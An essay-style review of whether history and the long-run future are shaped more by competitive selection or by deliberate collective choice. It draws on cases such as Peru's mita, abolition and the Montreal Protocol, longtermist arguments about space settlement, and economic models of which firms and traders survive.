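A long history of farming usually comes with other advantages, so it is hard to isolate the effect of institutions. The economist Melissa Dell found a cleaner comparison in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish made more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities just outside the mita's boundary did not have to send anyone.

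Dell compared districts on either side of part of the mita boundary in southern Peru, where the land and the people were similar. The districts had also paid similar taxes before the mita. If nothing else changed sharply at the boundary, the mita is the most likely cause of any sudden difference there today. Dell found that, almost two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

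Dell traces the gap to land and roads. The Spanish discouraged large estates inside the mita boundary because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Estates formed outside it, and their owners had enough political influence to get roads built. Families inside the boundary still have worse road connections and are more likely to farm only for themselves. The result is surprising because many economists blame large estates for Latin America's poverty. Dell claims only that the alternative in the mita districts was worse, not that the estates were good for their workers.

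Studies of this kind have since been criticised because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies that linked present outcomes to the distant past. In most of them, replacing the historical cause with randomly generated geographical patterns often gave a better fit. Dell's method is less prone to this problem than a comparison of whole countries because it tests for a break at a known line, but districts near the line still resemble their neighbours.

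The choice of cases is also a problem. Researchers look for old boundaries that left a trace, and a boundary whose effects vanished makes a less interesting paper. The mita is therefore good evidence that an institution's effects can outlast it by two centuries, but poor evidence that they usually do. It fits the idea of path dependence, since the Spanish drew the boundary to supply their mines and had no reason to consider how it would affect Peru's roads in the twenty-first century.

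### The abolition of slavery

In the late eighteenth century, campaigners in Britain and North America set out to end slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that their success was contingent, and that without the particular movement that grew out of Quaker activism, slavery might have lasted far longer and could even be widespread today.

Many historians have looked for an economic explanation for abolition instead. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined in economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that these colonies were still highly valuable to British trade when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The costs of abolition also count against Williams's argument. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for slave owners, about 40% of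 the government's annual spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years.

These figures are consistent with a weaker economic explanation. Industry had made Britain rich enough to afford the campaign, as Hanson's account of rising wealth would suggest. Enslaved people also made the system harder to maintain by revolting. The revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to an independent Haiti, and a large uprising in Jamaica began less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery.

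But wealth did not make abolition automatic. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. Slave prices in the American South were near their peak in 1860, and it took a civil war to end slavery there. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later used forced labour on a huge scale, so an industrial economy does not rule it out. This makes it unlikely that slavery ended simply because it became unprofitable. MacAskill's further claim, that slavery could have lasted until now, is much harder to test. Farming began independently in many places, but abolition was largely one connected process, because countries that abolished slavery strongly influenced the others.

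Britain gave up the profitable slave trade and remained the leading naval power, which is the important fact for the selection view. Britain also used that power to stop competitors from taking its place in the trade. British diplomats pressed Spain and Portugal into treaties against the trade, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships. Brazil then closed its own slave trade, though it kept slavery until 1888. Britain's deliberate choice prevailed partly because Britain could force its rivals to go along.

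### The agreement to protect the ozone layer

Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals by agreement, without a dominant navy to enforce it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

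This is probably the clearest case of states choosing a global outcome together. They foresaw a danger, agreed on a remedy before most of the harm had happened, and tightened the rules as they learned more.

However, the temptation to refuse the Montreal Protocol was unusually weak. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion at the same cost. The United States therefore did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, unlike the states with night shifts, where defecting was always the better choice. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of the largest expected to sell the substitutes.

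The treaty also gave other countries an incentive to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out had fewer trading partners as more joined. Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Monitoring worked here because the gas stays in the air long enough for distant stations to detect it.

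### Timescale and the means to coordinate

The slow changes in these cases fit competition best, and the fast ones fit deliberate choice. Farming took around 3,000 years to spread across Europe. A useful custom might need 500 to 1,000 years to spread by group replacement, and cavalry took a few centuries to produce vast empires. By contrast, Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, twenty years after campaigners formed their main committee against it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning about damage to the ozone layer.

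One explanation is that deliberate choices last only until selection has had time to undo them. The success of abolition so far is weak evidence against this. If free societies now made up 99% of the total and grew 1% less per generation than slave-owning ones, they would still be in the majority after 11,000 years. Two centuries are far too short to reveal a disadvantage of that size, if one exists.

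Another explanation is that people have only recently been able to choose collectively. Assadi points out that humanity could not decide between farming and foraging with Stone Age technology. A forager in the Balkans could not have known that farming would one day reach Ireland, let alone agreed with the people there to stop it. The spread of farming therefore shows the effects of competition when nobody can coordinate across a continent, but it is very weak evidence of what people would do if they could.

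The fast cases are also the recent ones, so these explanations are hard to separate with historical evidence. The evidence does show that having the means to coordinate is not enough. When governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, they had much the same diplomats, satellites and telephones that they had used to protect the ozone layer, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

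## Whether values can survive competition

The forager in the Balkans could not foresee where farming would lead, so he could not prepare for it. Agents who can foresee the effects of competition can adopt whatever practice wins and still keep their own aims. A state that cares about music could run its factories through the night like its rivals, then spend the proceeds on orchestras once it was safe. If this generally works, selection determines how agents behave while they compete, but not how they eventually use what they win.

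### Expanding first and living well later

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, made this argument about space in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. In Hanson's model of colonisation, the Locusts would win because they put all their resources into expansion. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives after they get to the most distant galaxies they can reach.

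During the expansion, the Eudaimonians' only extra burden is a set of instructions. Both civilisations would send probes that need AI systems, star maps and extensive technical knowledge to travel and replicate. Shulman guessed that instructions to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to this data. A probe also carries fuel, engines and factories, so he put the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, or about four light days. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The figures are guesses, but even a penalty a million times larger would leave the Eudaimonians only 10,000 light years behind, a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

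The race ends long before such a small penalty matters, because the universe is expanding and galaxies more than some billions of light years away recede too fast for anyone to reach. In an endless universe without expansion, any penalty would eventually be fatal. If the two civilisations started ten light years apart, the Locusts' lead would exceed that distance after ten trillion light years of travel, and they could then surround the Eudaimonians.

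The Locusts might also waste resources to gain speed, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to build slightly faster rockets. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do the same wherever the gain was noticeable, because it would leave them with more systems to live in. They would stop as the reachable universe filled up and extra speed gained them less. Even if they had to burn everything within the first 90% of the distance they travelled, the remaining outer shell would contain 27% of the total volume.

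Hanson agreed that patient competitors could keep a large share in this way, but said it would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

### Selection for patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues more generally, in *Why might the future be good?*, that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants it full of copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. Whoever is more willing to wait ends up with more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and after their spending one fortune grows by 4% a year and the other by 1%. After a century the first family is about 19 times as rich as the second, whether it is saving to build a hospital or to enrich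 its descendants.

Much of history does not look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals and people mostly follow drives and habits and rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so those with a direct drive to expand have outgrown those who would have had to work out that expansion served their goals. Second, people cannot copy their values exactly. A founder who wants her charity to last has to hire staff from the general population, and their values gradually replace hers. Neither explanation would apply to machines that planned over long periods and passed on their goals intact, so selection among them would do little to favour one long-term goal over another.

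One reader objected that the stable, far-sighted machines people could build in time might be too inefficient to compete with cruder designs. Christiano replied that a competitor that cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. This exception is important because planning for the next thousand years does not help a machine if a cruder one wins such a victory in the first ten.

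### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano later developed the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

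Christiano's assumption, a much looser version of this, is that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so keep their share of influence. If people and the AI systems loyal to them held 90% of the world's resources, and AI systems with alien goals held 10%, the people could expect to keep roughly 90% of the influence over the long run.

Real competition differs from noughts and crosses because both sides can lose. An agent that does not mind if a planet burns can threaten to burn it, and rivals who want the planet cannot convincingly make the same threat. Some goals are also easier to delegate. A company can check whether an AI system has made a profit much more easily than whether it has made people's lives better, so systems that reliably pursue profit may be easier to build.

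The computer engineer Wei Dai raised another problem, that people make mistakes about their long-term interests and an AI system that defers to them may have to respect those mistakes. A rival system working for itself would not have this handicap. Christiano answered that he had broad instructions in mind, such as gaining influence that the owner can use later while keeping the owner in control. Such instructions reduce the handicap, but owners would still have to want the right broad things.

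### Races and inherent advantages

In a public talk in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether good values could still lose if everyone had perfectly loyal AI systems. He first distinguishes the people who do the work from the people whose values direct it. Parents who hire a security guard do not need to be strong to protect their child. Similarly, people whose labour had become worthless could still shape the future if machines worked on their behalf.

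Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is a race that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, as the night shifts did. Suppose two civilisations race for 100 galaxies, burn 30 of them to gain speed and split the rest. Each ends up with 35, but could have had 50 if they had agreed to go slowly. Both would prefer the agreement, so the difficulty is making and keeping it. Carlsmith is optimistic about this, partly because better technology may make promises more credible.

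The other problem arises when some values have an inherent advantage. A Locust has no use for the thirty galaxies that an agreement would save, so it has no reason to slow down. Carlsmith imagines Locusts burning a galaxy as fast as possible to reach the next one 1% sooner. Competitors who want to live in the galaxy cannot copy this without destroying what they are competing for. Restraint can make sense when all parties would rather avoid a race, but restraint towards a Locust gives it more territory.

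Bargaining might still limit the damage. A Locust could prefer fifty galaxies for certain to a wasteful war over a hundred, and accept a border. The Eudaimonians would then keep their half, but the Locust would still consume the other half.

### Other ways that copying can fail

Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several more ordinary disadvantages that good values might have.

- Agents who refuse to lie, steal or break treaties cannot copy a rival who does all three.
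- The most competitive strategy might itself be terrible. If the most productive economy depends on suffering or tyranny, people who object to these lose something even by winning.
- Good values might require protecting frail biological humans, whom an enemy could threaten.
- An agent that does not care what its successors value saves the cost of keeping them loyal.
- Some values might be easier to persuade people of than others.
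- Less cautious agents can act sooner, even if they would have regretted their strategy on reflection.

A disadvantage that keeps slowing growth matters far more in the long run than a one-time loss, as in the dispute over loyal AI delegates.

Caution could set a civilisation back further than Shulman's estimate suggests. If the Eudaimonians spent a thousand years considering what a good life is before launching any probes, they would start about a thousand light years behind, a hundred thousand times the lag caused by their extra instructions. In the meantime, Locusts living ten light years away could settle every system around them. The Eudaimonians would do better to launch at once and send their conclusions later. Shulman allows for this, since the probes could carry an instruction to obey further orders. But a civilisation that was unsure whether to settle space at all could not launch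 first and decide later.

Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal societies reveals much about which values are competitive. The evidence covers roughly a century and a small fraction of possible political systems.

### Restricting competition

Agreements cannot remove an inherent advantage, so Carlsmith considers preventing agents with such an advantage from arising or becoming powerful. An authority might ban the creation of Locusts, and might also limit space settlement, reproduction, technical progress or weapons accumulation. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

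An authority with this much power could do great harm. It might be totalitarian or merely incompetent, and like a guild or monopoly it might keep out newcomers who would have done better. People who support central control tend to picture the version they favour, but they might get a different one. Locust-like values could also develop gradually inside the authority without anyone creating a Locust, because an army that comes to value weapons for their own sake may outgrow one that values them only for defence.

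Whether restricting competition is worth the risk depends partly on how bad a world of Locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and overcome rivals, and if any intelligent mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. He is less hopeful that pleasure and beauty would survive, and he doubts that cooperation between the powerful would lead to kindness towards the weak. He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable restrictions on competition, at least from Locust-like values, despite the danger of imposing them.

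Ending competition would not guarantee a good result either. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that a unified civilisation might simulate evolving life and reproduce its suffering on an astronomical scale. He would still be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition.

### Whether defence has the advantage in space

Restrictions would matter less if settlers could easily defend their claims. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and therefore estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The 20% figure depends on Locusts getting very little if defence were easy. This is plausible only if other civilisations reach most galaxies first, because easy defence would also protect the Locusts' claims.

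Robert Wiblin argues, in a video based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that known physics strongly favours the defender in a war between galaxies, so civilisations would probably keep whatever they settled first. A laser beam can arrive without warning, but it may have been travelling for millions of years and cannot change course, so it is useful mainly against targets whose position the attacker could predict. A fast projectile can adjust its course on the way, but it can only destroy things.

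To take territory, an invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the argument that this makes invasion very inefficient. The attacker can use equipment at home to launch the ships but cannot count on having any at the destination to stop them, so the ships have to carry fuel for braking. If a ship needs nine tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of its remaining mass, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives. The defender can meanwhile draw on the resources of a whole galaxy.

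Critics reply that a civilisation able to use all the energy of a galaxy might have invented something better than rockets, lasers and projectiles. The most efficient large structures might also be too big to dodge an attack, and a defender who avoided building them to stay safe would produce less. Even if defenders have the advantage between galaxies, they may not have it within one. Some military writers argue that conflict in space near Earth favours the attacker.

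Defences against invasion also do little against a weapon that destroys everything. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, warns of self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Vacuum decay would be a collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would spread and destroy whatever it reached. Every independent settlement adds to the chance of such a disaster. If a million star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one each year, a disaster would be more likely than not within about 700 years. JordanStone therefore thinks that a galactic civilisation would need extremely widespread and effective government.

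Nobody knows whether an agent could cause vacuum decay. If one could, even peaceful settlers with excellent defences would have reason to want an authority that could inspect everyone's laboratories.

### Crawford's model

The argument for patience also depends on which patient people are competing. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) uses the replicator equation to test Christiano's optimism. In the paper, longtermists are people who care strongly about the future, and shorttermists are people who do not. Aligned longtermists are longtermists who broadly share Christiano's values.

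In his first example, aligned longtermists begin as 1% of the population and everyone else is a shorttermist. The longtermists' growth rate is 10% higher, so they eventually become almost the whole population. Crawford says they reach 5% within 7 steps, but his equation gives a slower result. Their ratio to the others has to rise from 1/99 to 1/19, or by a factor of about 5.2. With growth rates of 1.1 and 1, this takes

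t = ln(99/19)/0.1 ≈ 16.5,

so about 17 steps. At step 7 they have only 2%. His figures for a 50% advantage do fit the equation, with about a tenth of the population after 5 steps and 60% after 10. The mistake changes the speed of the longtermists' success but not the eventual outcome.

He then adds fanatics, who also care about the future but want something that Christiano would find terrible. They start at 0.2%, with a growth rate of 1.8. Aligned longtermists start at 1% with a rate of 1.5, and the remaining 98.8% are shorttermists with a rate of 1. The equation gives these shares:

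| Time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | almost 0% |

At first, aligned longtermists gain share because they grow faster than the average. As the fanatics spread, the average growth rate rises, and at about step 8.4 it passes the aligned longtermists' constant rate of 1.5. Their share then falls, a reversal that the first eight steps alone would not show.

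Crawford does not expect any fanatical group to keep such an advantage forever. In his example, ten groups of fanatics take turns growing at a rate of 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some group is always growing faster than the aligned longtermists, whose rate stays at 1.5. But each group of fanatics averages only 0.92 over ten steps, so the aligned longtermists go from 5% of the population to more than 90%. Short bursts of fanaticism may do little lasting damage to the aligned longtermists' share, unless fanatics use a burst to kill their opponents or lock in their own values.

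The model separates two claims in Christiano's argument. The fanatics' victory is consistent with the first, that selection favours patience, since the fanatics are patient too. It counts against the second, that patient people's values would be fairly close to his own. The growth rates are invented, so the model cannot show which group will win. Crawford himself argues that nobody has a principled way to estimate them.

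He also questions whether patient people would gain influence over impatient ones. People who care about the distant future have more reason to worry about irreversible mistakes, so they may hesitate while others act. A ruler who thinks only of the next few years can still reshape institutions for centuries. This is a good reason to doubt that caring about the future is enough to control it, though a patient group could learn to act quickly when delay is dangerous.

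### Which values the survivors would have

Christiano expected that, if bargaining succeeded, humanity's long-term preferences would produce a future perhaps ten times worse than his own values would, but probably not a thousand times worse. He thought people tend to be fair-minded when they consider the distant future, and that their concern usually widens once their basic needs are met. He also thought altruists could create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because few others would try to create large numbers of happy lives.

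Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people's values will stay as close as they are now. People agree on the importance of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. With much greater technical power, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences might build very different worlds. The essay compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same point in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. It considers a very good future more likely to come from compromise between people with different aims, some of whom are trying to do good, than from general agreement. Such compromise requires enough well-meaning people to keep some bargaining power.

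Tomasik thinks strategic altruists may keep some power, since they can fight as hard for it as egoists do. But he expects them to remain a minority. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition may eliminate. Cooperation between powerful agents would probably continue because it benefits them, while compassion for animals or other powerless beings might not.

Tomasik also doubts that a longer time horizon gives altruists much advantage. Companies and rich people already have great influence, and it is unclear how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI becomes the main source of power, rich egoists will invest in that too. Some of them may expect to live for billions of years, which would make them as patient as any altruist. Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, partly because people can often make an equally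 convincing argument for the opposite. He starts by guessing that the mix of egoism and altruism in the far future will resemble the mix among powerful people today.

That guess is a useful check on models with invented growth rates, but today's elites are weak evidence about machines that might copy their goals exactly. The disagreement with Christiano also depends on what one values. If altruists with 1% of the resources could create most of the happiness, they might be enough to make the future good. For Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with suffering, the other 99% matters more, because the minority's happiness would not help beings who suffered elsewhere.

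### What each side has to assume

Shulman's optimism requires that the reachable universe run out before small disadvantages add up, that having a goal be only a small disadvantage, and that nobody be able to easily seize or destroy what others have settled. The limit on expansion is the best supported of these, since it follows from standard cosmology. The last condition is much less certain because it depends on weapons that nobody has built.

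The psychological assumption is that agents can postpone what they value. One reader of Carlsmith's talk pointed out that "values" can mean a goal, such as creating as much happiness as possible, or a way of living by which an animal or a culture survives. Goals are easy to postpone. The state that loves music can introduce night shifts now and pay for orchestras later. But if a state wants its workers to sleep at night, introducing night shifts means giving up what it values for as long as the competition lasts. Similarly, if Shulman's argument is right, the Eudaimonians can still create the happy lives they plan for the end, but those who do the work until then will not necessarily have happy lives themselves.

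The pessimists' argument requires that waste, cruelty or recklessness bring an advantage that lasts long enough to matter, and that agents willing to exploit it arise and gain power. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to search all possible values for one that would beat a given rival, since actual competition may never produce an agent with that value. Shulman adds that launching the first probes would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and that few people would get excited about probes that only make more probes. This is a better reason to doubt that someone would deliberately create Locusts than to doubt that organisations would slowly come to value growth for its own sake.

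There may also be no single most competitive set of values. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Different values might similarly do best in different places or at different times, which would give more of them a chance to survive.

Shulman and Christiano both assume that agents' preferences stay stable for as long as the competition lasts. Eudaimonians with time-inconsistent preferences might plan to expand first and enjoy their resources later, but then settle at the first pleasant star they reach and leave the rest of the galaxy to the Locusts.

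## Whether competition produces rational agents

Competition might eliminate agents with time-inconsistent preferences, such as Eudaimonians who stop expanding too soon. If it reliably eliminated everyone who behaved irrationally, forecasters would not have to choose between selection models and rational-agent models. Selection would explain why the survivors behave rationally, and a rational-agent model would predict what they do next. Economists have debated whether competition eliminates irrational agents since the 1950s, mostly about firms and traders.

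### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the problem that nobody can simply maximise profit when the future is uncertain. If a shop owner is deciding whether to open a second branch, each choice has a range of possible profits. The ranges usually overlap, so the owner cannot know which choice will bring the larger profit. Shops that make money survive, whether they made it through planning, habit or luck, and others close.

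Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road. Someone who knew where the petrol was could predict the traffic without assuming that any driver knew. Economists can make similar predictions about firms. Suppose wages rise and no employer responds. Firms that already use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm has changed how much it uses.

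In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists could treat firms as if they rationally maximised their expected returns. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had worked out the best position. He argued that firms that happened to act like profit maximisers would prosper and expand, whatever the real basis of their decisions, and the others would lose resources.

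Alchian had claimed only that survivors make a positive profit. To do that, a firm has to be better than its actual competitors, which may all be quite bad. He also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky, especially if thousands of others started at the same time.

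### What selection needs

The economist Sidney Winter, who developed an evolutionary theory of firms with Richard Nelson, replied that selection works only on the variants present and needs time and a stable environment. His objection comes from within the evolutionary tradition, since Hodgson traces Nelson and Winter's research to Alchian's influence. Defenders of profit maximisation also admire Alchian's paper, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009).

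Suppose the most profitable price for a loaf is $4, but every baker charges either $2 or $3. Competition may leave only the $3 bakers, who will look successful without maximising profit. Alchian accepted this point. He compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks. The grasshopper can reach the top of its own rock but might have to climb down to get any higher. He added that trial and error stops working when conditions change. For example, a baker who raises her prices in the same month that a rival closes cannot tell which event increased her profit.

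Lewontin's condition of inheritance also applies to firms, so a baker who charges $4 by accident and goes back to $3 the next week does nothing to spread the better price.

### A bet on a biased coin

A simple bet shows how much time selection needs and what it favours. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and bets on either side pay even odds, so a dollar on the correct side becomes two. Ann bets all her wealth every round, with 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Her wealth is 1.2 times as large after heads and 0.8 times as large after tails. Bob splits his wealth equally and always ends up where he started. Because gains and losses multiply, the useful measure is the average change in the logarithm of wealth, which for Ann is

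0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round.

Bob's long-run growth rate is zero. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, Ann has about 7.5 times her original wealth, and Bob has about 13% as much as she does. But luck matters for a long time, and Bob has roughly an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, his chance is less than one in a thousand.

The environment also has to stay the same. If the coin starts landing tails 60% of the time after the first 100 rounds, the typical total after 200 rounds is 100 heads and 100 tails. Ann is then left with less than 2% of her original wealth, far behind Bob, who never learned anything about the coin.

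Carol knows as much about the coin as Ann does, but she wants to maximize her expected wealth, so she bets everything on heads. Her expected wealth grows by 20% a round, compared with 4% for Ann, but a single tail ruins her. She has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds, which would leave her with 1,024 times her original wealth. She is almost certain to lose everything eventually.

Carol nevertheless meets every condition for a rational agent, with wealth as her utility. Ann might split her bets out of habit, without any consistent ranking of outcomes. Selection in this game therefore favours agents who follow a rule for growth, and being rational is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it.

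Carol's rule can even win if the risks are separate. Suppose there are a hundred Carols, each with her own coin, and every winner splits her doubled wealth between two heirs, who also get their own coins. The Carols' total wealth then tends to grow by 20% a round, and they have almost no chance of dying out. A hundred Anns with separate coins would average only 4%. A gamble that suits one firm among thousands could therefore be disastrous for a world government, because there would be no others like it to carry on if it failed.

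### Which traders survive in a market

In a real market the odds depend on what traders believe and how rich they are. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, describe a simple case where all traders save the same share of their wealth and value wealth by its logarithm. The price of a claim that pays $1 on heads is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Ann believes in a 60% chance of heads, Bob believes in 50% and they are equally rich, the price is 55 cents. Both pay the same prices, so Bob falls behind Ann exactly as fast as he did at even odds. After 100 rounds Ann typically has most of the money and the price has risen to about 59 cents, which is more accurate even though neither trader has learned anything.

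Accurate beliefs do not guarantee success if traders save fixed shares of their wealth. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that such a market can favour irrational investment rules and drive out rational ones. Suppose Dan correctly believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads but dislikes risk, so he splits his bets 55/45. Eve wrongly believes the chance is 58% and splits hers 58/42. After 1,000 rounds Eve is typically about 70 times as rich as Dan, because her mistake slows the growth of her wealth less than his caution slows his.

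The result changes if traders also choose how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied markets of this kind. Where markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible event, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. For repeated independent events such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

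s = ln β − Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k),

where p_k is the true probability of event k and q_k is the probability the trader assigns to it. The discount factor β measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.95 values a given benefit next round at 95% of the same benefit now. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

The second term of the index is a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. Ann's penalty is zero and Bob's is 0.020, the same as the gap in their growth rates. But Bob can make up for it by being more patient. If his β is 0.98 and Ann's is 0.95, his index is about −0.040 and hers is −0.051. Ann gradually disappears from the market, and the price of the claim on heads settles at Bob's mistaken 50 cents.

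Selection can also make a market less accurate when nobody has correct beliefs. Suppose the true chance of heads is 60%, and Bob, who believes it is 50%, trades with Frank, who believes it is 70%. If they begin with equal wealth and equal patience, their errors cancel out and the price is 60 cents. But Frank's penalty is 0.023, slightly more than Bob's, so he eventually loses nearly all his wealth and the price moves to 50 cents. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises the standard models because, by favouring the most accurate trader, they eliminate any benefit from combining people with opposite biases.

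Among traders who learn by updating probabilities, complete markets favour those who considered the truth possible from the start. Blume and Easley find that, within this group, traders who consider a narrower set of possibilities have an advantage. For example, if coin tosses are independent, a trader who also allows each toss to depend on the last one has more to learn and falls behind a trader who considers only independent tosses. A trader whose narrower set excludes the truth would do worse than both.

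These results have demanding conditions. Traders must dislike risk, and the value of a little extra consumption must rise without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The theorem therefore does not cover Carol, who does not mind a high chance of ending up with nothing. The proof also assumes limits on the economy's total resources, and its conclusions may fail if those resources grow too fast. This limitation matters for forecasts about civilisations that expand into space.

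If markets are incomplete, the selection result can fail, and traders' preferences can affect who survives. Suppose people can invest only in a single farm, so accurate beliefs don't help anyone choose a better investment. A realist reinvests 95% of her wealth each year. An optimist who overestimates the harvest might reinvest 97%, depending on how he values present and future consumption. They earn the same return, but after 100 years the ratio of his wealth to hers has grown about eightfold.

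Long-run competition between states looks more like an incomplete market, because nobody can buy a reliable contract that pays out after a nuclear war or the collapse of a civilisation. The theorems are also only weak evidence that competition produces rational agents, since every trader in them already maximises expected utility. The traders differ in patience and accuracy, but none has circular preferences, which others might exploit.

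### Populations that never settle

Even if selection favours successful strategies, the population may not end up playing as rational players would. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes how players might reach one by reasoning if they are all rational, start from the same beliefs and know these things about one another. People who copy what works might also reach one, depending on the game.

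Imitation can lead people away from an equilibrium. Suppose telephones are free but useless unless the person you want to call has one too. A world without telephones is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by getting one alone. But a few owners who call one another do better than everyone else, so others copy them until everybody has a telephone.

In other cases the population never settles. Imagine that pikemen beat cavalry, cavalry beats archers and archers beat pikemen. Rational generals who know nothing about their opponents' plans would choose each type with a probability of one third, since any other pattern could be exploited. Now let armies spread according to the replicator equation, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The three growth rates always add up to zero, and so does the average growth rate, which means that

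x_pikes × x_cavalry × x_archers

never changes. If half the armies use pikes and a quarter use each of the others, this product is 1/32. With equal shares it would be 1/27, so the population can never reach equal shares. It circles around them forever.

Biologists have observed similar cycles in side-blotched lizards. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males cooperate to keep out yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that games of this form have no evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a strategy that, once everybody follows it, can resist any small group using a different one.

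A forecaster who assumed rational generals would be right about the average over a full cycle but could be badly wrong about any particular century. Competition among imitators is therefore not always a substitute for reasoning. A reply to a reader's comment on *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* acknowledges that cycling among imitators does not mean highly rational players would also cycle.

### What the survivors would want

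Competition could produce rational agents who care about something other than profit. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey models in which people maximise whatever utility function they have, while material gains determine which utility functions spread. The models assume rationality, so they cannot explain it, but they can show that selection favours self-interest when the population is large, people meet at random and nobody can see what others want.

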